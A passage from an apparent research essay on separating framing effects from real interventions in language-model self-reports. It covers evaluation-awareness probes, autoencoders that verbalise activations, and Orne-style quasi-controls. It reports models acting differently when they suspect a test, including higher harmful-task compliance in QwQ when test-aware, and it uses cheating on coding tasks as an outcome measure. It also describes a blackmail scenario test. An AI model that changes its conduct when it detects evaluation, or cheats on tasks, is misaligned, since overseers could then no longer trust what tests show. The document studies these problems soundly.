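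A probe may also respond to the form of a prompt. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B in the usual way, using benchmark questions as examples of tests and user messages as examples of ordinary use. When she rewrote ordinary messages in benchmark formats such as multiple choice, a probe classed 94.5% of them as tests. After she trained it on both formats in both categories, the error fell to 7.2%. Even this probe may have learned to recognise the four collections of prompts, because it was evaluated on prompts from the same collections it was trained on.

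A probe for calm could fail in the same way. If researchers trained it on peaceful and distressing texts, it might respond to the soothing words of a relaxation exercise regardless of their effect on the model. To prevent this, researchers would need to include soothing words in both categories of training examples.

### Translating activations into text

A probe looks only for the property its designer chose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a pair of models at Anthropic to describe activations in ordinary language. The verbaliser receives an activation vector h and writes a short explanation. The reconstructor receives only the explanation and tries to recover the vector, producing ĥ. Training reduces the average squared distance between them:

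L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers compare L with the error from always guessing the average vector. On this scale, 0 means no improvement over that guess and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Their autoencoders reached 0.6–0.8. The training does not directly reward true or readable explanations, so the researchers first train both models on readable summaries.

Researchers used explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations to look for test awareness. In one safety test, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and could blackmail him. In one run, Claude declined without saying that it suspected a test, but an explanation of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

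When an explanation refers to a test, nobody can check it against what the model actually believes. The researchers instead made three changes that should make the model more or less likely to suspect a test. For each transcript, they took explanations at 50 random points in the response and counted the transcript as test-aware if any of them referred to a test.

- They compared tests with real use. More than 5% of transcripts counted as test-aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10, Claude never mentioned a test. The figure for real coding sessions was 4% (2 of 50), and both of those sessions were about designing evaluations.
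- They steered Claude towards or away from test awareness. The measured rate rose or fell accordingly in all six evaluations they tried.
- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. The rate fell or stayed the same in each, though some of the differences were within the noise.

This is good evidence that the measure tracks relative levels of test awareness. It does not give the model's actual degree of suspicion, and 50 samples can miss a brief thought. On the blackmail test, the explanations showed less awareness than Claude's own words did.

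The explanations often get the general theme of a text right but include made-up quotations or names. The researchers therefore put more trust in broad claims that recur at several points. They can check claims about the text against the text, but they have no such check for claims about what the model is thinking. The verbaliser is a language model, so it could infer something that the activation doesn't contain.

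A related tool, the activation oracle, answers a researcher's questions about an activation, which brings back the problem of leading questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10%, and that an oracle could give a false answer based on the cue in the question. An autoencoder's explanation is better evidence in this respect, because nobody has asked the autoencoder about calm. But the blog post *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, by jaisood, argues that an explanation can name an influence on a model without showing whether that influence changed the outcome. An explanation that mentioned relief would have the same limitation.

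### Testing whether a description changes the state

Behavioural and internal measures could both help answer Szeider's open question. After a model has used the sham relief tool, a researcher could make two copies of the conversation. In one, the researcher would ask the model to rate its strain. In the other, the researcher would give it an unrelated programming task that it cannot complete honestly, and record how often it cheats and how active its "calm" representation is while it works. Copies of conversations in which the model used the neutral tool would provide the comparison.

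Suppose the rating falls after the relief tool. The other two measures could then change in four ways.

| Cheating on the unrelated task | "Calm" representation during the task | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Only the report changed |
| Falls | Stronger | The state changed as well |
| Unchanged | Stronger | Unclear: the model may still be representing the topic of the description |
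| Falls | Unchanged | Unclear: the words may affect behaviour by another route, or the internal measure may miss the change |

The top row is evidence against a change of state only if both measures move when the researcher steers the model towards calm in the same set-up. Otherwise, the measures may be insensitive. A stronger "calm" representation is also ambiguous by itself, because it might reflect calm that the model has only read about.

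A further experiment could test whether the rating depends on the "calm" representation. The researcher would leave the description in the context but hold the representation at the level it had in the neutral runs. If the rating still fell, something other than the representation would be lowering it, which would be evidence that only the report had changed. If the rating no longer fell, and cheating returned to its usual rate, the case that the model's state had changed would be much stronger.

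Such an edit can also damage the model's ability to answer. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the surface-cue directions from the models' activations in the steering study, steering almost stopped affecting self-reports. Removing the same number of random directions left the effect intact. But removing the surface-cue directions also shifted the answers of unsteered models, so it may have disrupted how they produce ratings in general. The experiment on calm would need the same two checks, one with random directions and one on unsteered models.

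### When framing changes behaviour and activations too

The main objection to these measures is that framing can affect them too. Abdelnabi and Salem asked models to use a tool to carry out harmful tasks such as forging an academic transcript. QwQ complied with 69.7% of requests that named an invented institution, such as "Test University", and with 36.2% of those that named a real one. Making QwQ more test-aware raised its compliance on real names to 56.3%, while making it less test-aware lowered compliance to 28.8%. In Qwen3-32B, reducing test awareness instead raised compliance, from 20.1% to 41.8%. A relief tool that looks like part of an experiment might therefore change how often a model cheats without making it calmer.

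Testing behaviour in a separate session answers this objection well for steering and fine-tuning. The researcher can apply the intervention in a new conversation that never describes it, so the description can't cause a change in behaviour there. This doesn't work when the intervention is itself a soothing description, because a new conversation would remove it. The researcher can instead copy the conversation, asking for the rating in one copy and setting the programming task in the other. This keeps the rating out of the task, but the description is still in the context.

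An unrelated task reduces the remaining problem because the expected behaviour is harder to infer. A model that has read about relief can easily work out that its strain rating should fall, but it is less obvious that it should stop cheating on code. However, the link between calm and cheating is now public, and future models may learn it in training. A task far removed from the description might also miss a real change, but using several tasks would make this less likely.

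The researcher can also run a quasi-control by asking a fresh copy of the model to predict the result from a description of the experiment. If its predictions are no better than chance but the behaviour shifts reliably, the shift probably isn't caused by the model inferring what the experimenter hopes to find. The model could still be imitating calm characters from its training data, which doesn't require it to predict the result. But if that imitation carries over to tasks the description never mentioned, and depends on the same internal representation as the rating, it is unclear how the imitation differs from a change of state.

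## Designs that separate the framing's effect from the intervention's

To measure how much a framing affects a report, a researcher has to vary the framing or find out what it reveals about the expected answer. Psychologists, drug researchers and economists have developed several ways of doing this with people. Most are easier with models, because a researcher can copy a conversation, change one sentence and run it again, with no memory carried over between runs.

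### Orne's quasi-controls

An ordinary control group goes through an experiment without receiving the treatment. In 1969 Orne proposed three other comparisons, which he called quasi-controls. The people in them stop acting as subjects and help the researcher find out what the experiment's cues reveal.

Researchers can question subjects after the experiment. Orne wanted to learn what subjects thought the study was about, what result they thought the investigator hoped for, and how they expected other people to react. He suggested using a second interviewer, because subjects may find it awkward to tell the experimenter that they didn't believe him. Subjects may also work out the hypothesis only at the end of the experiment or during the interview. To find out when this happens, a researcher can stop different groups at different points and question each as though the experiment were over, but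 Orne acknowledged that this is slow and expensive.

In what Orne called the non-experiment, people see the equipment and hear the instructions but never undergo the procedure. They then complete the same tests as if they had. Bem used this method in 1967 to challenge research on cognitive dissonance, the theory that people change their attitudes to fit what they have done. The theory was attractive partly because it seemed to predict results that common sense would not. But people who had only heard the experiments described gave much the same answers as the real subjects. Orne thought this made the original studies far less compelling, though not necessarily wrong. He wanted later experiments to produce results that outsiders fail to predict.

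The most elaborate quasi-control uses simulators, who pretend that a treatment has affected them. In hypnosis research, this is called the real-simulator design. The researcher recruits some people who are easy to hypnotise and others who can't be hypnotised, and tells the second group to fake being hypnotised, without any special training. A different experimenter then runs the session without knowing who is faking, so he treats everyone alike. The simulators know that he doesn't know. Corneille and Lush cite studies in which experimenters could not tell simulators from hypnotised subjects.

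Orne's group used simulators to study what happens when a hypnotist disappears. While each subject was tapping a foot to imaginary music, the tape recorder stopped and the desk lamp went out. The experimenter muttered about a fuse and ran from the room. Five of the six hypnotised subjects came round gradually, while five of the six simulators kept up the act for the full half hour. The difference was statistically significant, but Orne drew no conclusion about hypnosis from it, because the simulators said they had realised the power failure was staged. The overhead lights had stayed on, a recording machine had kept running, and the room had an obvious one-way mirror. The hypnotised subjects might have noticed the same things.

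The researchers removed the mirror, hid their means of observation and made every light and machine in the room fail at once. This time, five of six simulators stopped pretending as soon as they were alone, while the hypnotised subjects again took a while to come out of hypnosis. Orne was now willing to interpret the difference. The groups were tiny, but the simulators had served their purpose of showing whether the deception worked.

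### Quasi-controls for models

Questioning after the experiment is easy to adapt to language models. A researcher can copy a conversation at any point and ask the copy what the experiment is testing and what result the researcher hopes for. The original continues without the question in its context, so asking doesn't use up a subject, which was the problem that bothered Orne. This use of copies is still a proposal. The copy's answer shows what the model can infer when asked, but the model may not have made that inference when it gave its report.

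A model might also avoid admitting something. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tried a list experiment, a survey method in which respondents say only how many statements apply to them, so no single admission is visible. The method did not help where direct questions about the models' behaviour had failed.

In a non-experiment, the researcher describes the intervention to a fresh, untreated copy of the model and asks what a treated model would report. Researchers have already tried similar designs. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models that answered from a description of a situation predicted their own behaviour very poorly, scoring +0.04. Answers to questions about AI assistants in general scored +0.16. The little information in the models' answers therefore seems to have been about assistants in general, which a model can learn from its training data without examining itself.

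*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* includes a text-only observer, a copy of the model that sees only the visible output. If the observer can tell a real intervention from a sham as well as the treated model can, the treated model's report need not draw on its internal state. Ferrara tested eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, and none could distinguish real interventions from shams, which left little for an observer to explain. Their pooled AUROC was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. He notes that his observer results come from the weakest version of that control.

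*UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) uses models to check experiments on people before recruiting participants. The system generates 50 simulated participants with different backgrounds and examines their reasoning for signs that they understood a question differently. In one draft survey, a question about how often people encounter AI-generated content mixed exposure with the ability to recognise it. This check is useful even if the simulated answers are unrealistic, because an ambiguous question needs rewriting. Another proposal is to test a draft self-report prompt in the same way, looking for reasoning about which answer the researcher hopes for.

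In a simulator version, researchers would privately instruct an untreated copy to behave as if it had been steered towards calm. An interviewer who doesn't know which copies were steered would then question both kinds. This also remains a proposal, and it would work best with an outcome that simulators can't anticipate. Concept injection already provides one. A simulator could claim to notice an injected thought, but even if it knew Lindsey's list of 50 words, it would guess the right one about 2% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials.

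Simulators could also show which details in a report are not evidence of detection, since any detail that simulators add too can be discounted. When a model described an injected concept as "overly intense", Lindsey thought the prompt had probably inspired the phrase. A report of calm has no hidden word to get right, so a simulator could probably give a plausible one.

### Why a matching simulation proves little

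Suppose a steered model rates its calm at 5.5 out of 7, and an unsteered copy role-playing a steered model gives the same rating. The prompt's wording is then enough to produce that rating, but the steered model's own rating may still have come from the steering.

Orne's sleeping pill, the sedative sodium amytal, works even though people who never take it can imitate its effects on a concentration test. Questioning the people who took it also wouldn't show whether the drug or their beliefs caused the effects. After a large dose, nearly everyone would fall asleep and then conclude that they had taken a sleeping pill, so the effect would have caused the belief.

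The remedy is to change the cues. If the researcher describes the capsules as a drug for blood flow, people in the non-experiment no longer have a reason to do badly on the concentration test, but those who swallow the capsules should still do badly. Similarly, a researcher could tell a model only that a procedure alters some of its activations, check that a fresh copy doesn't predict calm, and then see whether the steered model still reports calm.

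Orne treated quasi-controls as tests of an experiment's design. If real and simulated reports match, the researcher has not yet shown that the treatment did anything, and needs a better experiment. With language models, a match is especially weak evidence that the real reports are empty. Their training consists largely of learning to continue other people's text, so a capable model can probably imitate a true report as well as an empty one.

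A mismatch is more informative but also needs careful interpretation. Simulators may be unusually suspicious or evasive because of what the researcher asked them to do, or they may respond to cues that ordinary subjects overlook. With models, strong steering can also garble the writing, and a simulator's fluent report would then differ from the real one simply because the real one is garbled.

### Signalling the wish in both directions

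In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) announced a hoped-for result to participants instead of trying to hide it. They told some participants that they expected people who saw these instructions to do more of something than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. Both statements were true, since each referred only to people who saw that version. In a stronger wording, the researchers told participants that they would "do us a favor" by doing more or less.

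The economists ran these demand treatments with about 19,000 people on 11 tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger. Average behaviour differed between the two versions by 0.13 standard deviations with the weaker wording and by about 0.6 with the stronger wording.

These averages can serve as bounds. Let R(t, f) be the average response, where t is 1 for people who receive the treatment under study and 0 for those who don't, and f is + or − for the direction of the announced wish. Let N(t) be the average response people would give if they had no wish to please the experimenter. Nobody can observe N(t), but if the bounds hold, it lies between the two averages:

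R(t, −) ≤ N(t) ≤ R(t, +)

The true effect of the treatment then lies within a wider range:

R(1, −) − R(0, +) ≤ N(1) − N(0) ≤ R(1, +) − R(0, −)

In one experiment, participants pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, either for no bonus or for one cent per 100 points. The bounds on the bonus's effect were 0.67 to 0.75 standard deviations with the weaker wording and 0.23 to 1.21 with the stronger wording. Both ranges exclude zero, so a wish to please could not explain away the finding that pay increases effort.

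One of the method's two main assumptions is monotonicity, which means that announcing a wish for more doesn't reduce the average response, and announcing a wish for less doesn't raise it. de Quidt and colleagues tested this by giving people the same task twice, first without an announcement and then with the stronger wording. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't change and 5% moved in the opposite direction.

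The bounding assumption is that the announced wishes are strong enough for the natural response to fall between the responses they produce. In the economists' model, this holds if people find the announcement at least as informative as any hints already in the experiment. Nobody can test the assumption directly, and it can also fail if the announcement changes the natural response itself.

A third assumption, monotone sensitivity, matters only for comparing experiments. A wide gap between the two averages leaves room for a large hidden demand effect. To conclude that the hidden effect is larger than in an experiment with a narrow gap, a researcher must assume that the effect grows with the gap. This assumption can fail when the experiments lead people to form different beliefs about what the researcher wants.

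The bounding assumption about the natural response is hardest to accept for models, because telling a model that a procedure usually calms models may do more than reveal the experimenter's wish. The statement may also act as evidence or produce a placebo-like change. The weaker wording is better than "you will do us a favor," which a model may treat as an instruction, so that the bounds would mostly measure obedience. Orne suspected that people, too, respond better to subtle cues than to overt ones.

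Researchers, including Adas and colleagues, have given models opposite hints about opinions and facts. Using such pairs to put bounds on a model's self-report is still a proposal. Monotonicity would be easier to check in models than in people, because a researcher can give each announcement to a separate copy of the same conversation. The economists' participants could remember their first answer and try to be consistent with it.

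### Crossing the intervention with the framing

Drug researchers have long combined different treatments with different descriptions. In a 1962 study that Orne describes, Ross and colleagues gave people a stimulant (amphetamine), a sedative (chloral hydrate) or a placebo. They told some people to expect the stimulant's effects and others to expect the sedative's, and also gave the capsule to people who didn't know they were taking a drug. The drugs' effects depended on what people knew. An ordinary placebo trial can't show this, because everyone in it knows they may be receiving treatment.

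The same idea can test self-reports directly. A researcher runs a real and a sham intervention, each under three framings. If the real intervention steers the model towards calm, the researcher could tell the model that the procedure usually makes models calmer (the hoped-for framing), that it usually makes them more agitated (the counter-demand framing), or only that it changes some activations (the neutral framing). The sham would run the same code with the steering strength set to zero.

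Let R(t, f) now be the mean report, with t = 1 for the real intervention and t = 0 for the sham. The framing f is + for hoped-for, 0 for neutral and − for counter-demand. The intervention effect under one framing is

I(f) = R(1, f) − R(0, f)

and the demand effect with the intervention held fixed is

D(t) = R(t, +) − R(t, −)

Averaging I over the framings, and D over the real and sham conditions, gives the two overall effects. Their interaction is the amount by which one effect depends on the other:

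X = D(1) − D(0) = I(+) − I(−)

Here is an invented example, with calm rated from 1 to 7.

| | Counter-demand framing | Hoped-for framing | Demand effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham steering | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Real steering | 2.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Intervention effect | 0.5 | 0.5 | |

The steering raises the rating by 0.5 points under either framing, the framing raises it by 3.0 points with or without steering, and the interaction is zero. A researcher who compared only real steering under the hopeful description with sham steering under the discouraging one would find a difference of 5.5 − 2.0 = 3.5 points, seven times the effect of the steering. Any study that describes its treatment as helpful and its control as useless makes this kind of comparison.

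The economists' bounds on the same numbers run from 2.5 − 5.0 = −2.5 to 5.5 − 2.0 = 3.5. They are this wide because they allow hidden hints to push treated and untreated subjects in opposite directions. Opposite effects are much less likely if the two groups read identical text, so comparing the groups under the same framing gives a more useful estimate, 0.5. De Quidt and colleagues also tried announcing the same wish to both groups. They found that the difference between the groups is free of the bias only if the announcement settles what subjects believe the experimenter wants and both groups respond to it equally. An interaction near zero supports the second condition.

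The neutral framing shows how much each of the other framings contributes to a demand effect. If neutral sham runs in the example averaged 4.5, the hopeful description would have raised the average by only 0.5 points and the discouraging one would have lowered it by 2.5. Orne and Scheibe's panic-button study lacked this comparison. Even a neutral description contains cues, though, because asking about calm before and after a procedure hints that a change is expected.

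Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have come closest to this design with models, testing 24 prompts with and without an injection. If we treat their supportive document as the hoped-for framing and no document as neutral, the formulas give a framing effect of 0.6 percentage points without an injection (0.2% to 0.8%) and 39.6 points with one (0.3% to 39.9%), so the interaction is 39.0 points. A researcher who measured the framing's effect only in runs without an injection and subtracted it would have missed nearly all of the framing's effect in runs with one.

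A large interaction has several possible causes. In this case, the document made the model more sensitive to injections and readier to answer "yes", and it also lengthened the injection. In other experiments, steering might make a model more suggestible, as it seemed to when Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen about the cow. The ceiling of the rating scale can also produce an interaction. If sham runs with a hopeful framing already average 6.8 out of 7, real steering can add at most 0.2. The experiment on Qwen still lacks a counter-demand version, so the complete design remains a proposal.

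### Blinding a model

In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patient nor the doctor knows who received the drug. Blinding the patients keeps expectations equal across the groups, and blinding the doctors stops them from giving treated patients extra attention. When the intervention changes a model's activations or weights, a researcher can blind the model fairly easily by using exactly the same text in the real and sham conditions.

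The model must also be unable to learn about the treatment from its own writing. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) scores only the first token of the model's answer about whether, and at which position, someone intervened, because the model has not yet written anything in its answer that could reveal the treatment. A description of feeling calm needs more words, so for longer reports the researcher can ask twice on the same transcript, once with steering on and once with it off. Fine-tuning can also unblind the model by teaching it which answer to expect. A suitable sham would train the model for equally long on similar text that lacks the content meant to produce the effect.

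Side effects sometimes reveal to patients which treatment they received. Orne therefore recommended active placebos, which mimic a drug's side effects without its main action. The equivalent for steering is a vector that disturbs the model without pushing it towards the concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried random noise of the same size as their concept vectors, and it barely changed the probability of "yes".

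But a random vector of equal size may do less damage than a concept vector, so it may be harder for the model to notice. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* calls for random vectors that disrupt later processing to the same degree. Such active shams are difficult to match properly. Ferrara achieved the match in one model, overshot it in another, and used random vectors of a fixed size in the other six.

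Using identical text in both conditions makes the cues equal but doesn't remove them. Orne discusses the psychologist Charles Slack's suggestion to replace the experimenter with written instructions and machines that record the answers. Orne thought this would largely prevent the experimenter's expectations from affecting the results, but that subjects would still guess what the study was about. Most experiments on language models already work as Slack suggested. The main exceptions are interviews with follow-up questions, where the interviewer, whether a person or a model, shouldn't know which condition the subject is in.

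### When the intervention is itself text

A researcher can't hide a relaxation exercise from the model that reads it, but can change what the prompt calls it. The design proposed below keeps the wording of the exercise fixed and varies this label.

| Text in the prompt | Described as a relaxation exercise | Described as a sample for proofreading |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing exercise | Content and promise | Content without the promise |
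| Passage from a vacuum cleaner manual | Promise without the content | Neither |

Comparing the columns gives the effect of the label, and comparing the rows gives the effect of the content. If the manual lowered anxiety scores as much as the breathing exercise did when the prompt promised relaxation, the breathing instructions would have added nothing. A researcher could also add a label that promises agitation.

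The separation is incomplete, because a breathing exercise suggests calm however it is labeled. A difference between the rows therefore combines the effect of the exercise with the effect of what its wording implies about the desired answer. The label "proofreading" may also change which parts of the text the model attends to.

Szeider has tried part of this approach by giving the same inert tool different descriptions. A relief tool that really deleted the rejected submissions could have the same description as the sham and return the same message. But the model could detect that the submissions were gone, so the blinding would be imperfect.

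Research on explanations has also used placebo texts. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) gave two models acting as judges a real explanation, a placebo explanation or none. Accuracy was 47.9% with the real explanation, 45.8% with the placebo and 45.0% with neither, with no statistically reliable difference. The judges' average confidence was slightly higher with the real explanation (3.95) and the placebo (3.90) than with neither (3.81). Without the placebo, a researcher might have attributed that whole rise to the content of the real explanations.

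### Graders, wordings and sample sizes

Free-text reports need a grader, often another model. The grader should see the reply without the description that came before it, since a description that says to expect calm could influence how the grader interprets an ambiguous answer. The researcher can also ask the grader to guess which replies came from steered models. If it guesses well, something in the replies reveals the condition. Orne had experimenters guess which subjects were really hypnotised. Their guesses were close to random, but the subjects they believed to be hypnotised often behaved differently from the rest, which he took as a sign of unequal treatment.

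Each framing also needs several paraphrases. Bose cites a study by Pagliaro of eleven biases in eight models, in which the uncertainty due to the wording of prompts was larger than the ordinary statistical uncertainty for most of the biases. Running one wording thousands of times doesn't help with this. If P is the number of paraphrases and n the number of conversations for each, the standard error of a framing's average is roughly

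√(w²/P + c²/(Pn))

where w is the standard deviation between wordings and c the standard deviation between conversations with the same wording. Take invented values of w = 0.5 and c = 1.0. With one wording and 200 conversations, the standard error is about 0.50. With ten wordings and 20 conversations each, it is about 0.17, at the same cost. If the real and sham conditions use the same paraphrases, most of the variation between wordings cancels out of the intervention effect. It does not cancel out of the demand effect.

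Separate conversations also matter for the statistics. Ratings from the same conversation are not independent, because the model can read its earlier answers. Szeider collected 31 before-and-after pairs from Claude Opus 4.5 in ten runs. He allowed for the grouping statistically and obtained a p-value of about 10⁻²⁵. When he reduced each run to a single average, the drop was almost the same (1.51 points instead of 1.48), but the p-value rose to about 2 × 10⁻⁶. For GPT-5.1, averaging raised the p-value from 0.011 to 0.025. Bose also says that his 41,904 model calls are not independent samples, since they come from repeated items and seeds. He calculates his intervals from the 120 to 160 usable answers in each condition.

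If the intervention effect is close to zero, the researcher should ask how large an effect the data can rule out. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* uses an equivalence test for this and limits any advantage over guessing to less than 0.15 percentage points of AUROC. Ferrara also showed that his method could have detected a real ability by running it on a model trained to report such interventions, which correctly identified all 100 treated and all 100 sham trials. It also helps to record more than a yes or no. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same answer about whether something had changed, but its stated confidence was lower after real interventions and separated them from shams with an AUROC of 0.647.

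### Adding a behavioural outcome

The design with real and sham steering separates the effect of the framing from the effect of the steering's active component. It can't show whether the framing changed only the model's rating or also its state. Testing that requires a behavioural measure, such as how often the model cheats on an unrelated programming task, taken in separate copies of the same conversations.

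Suppose, in the invented example, that models cheat in 30% of sham runs and 20% of steered runs, whichever description they read. The steering would have changed both the ratings and the behaviour, while the 3.0-point demand effect would appear only in the ratings. If the hopeful description also reduced cheating in the sham runs, a placebo-like change would become a serious possibility. Researchers have measured models' behaviour under steering and have varied the framing of models' reports, but combining both with real and sham interventions is still a proposal. With two interventions, three framings, ten paraphrases and 20 conversations for each combination, the design would need 1,200 conversations for the ratings and another 1,200 for the task.
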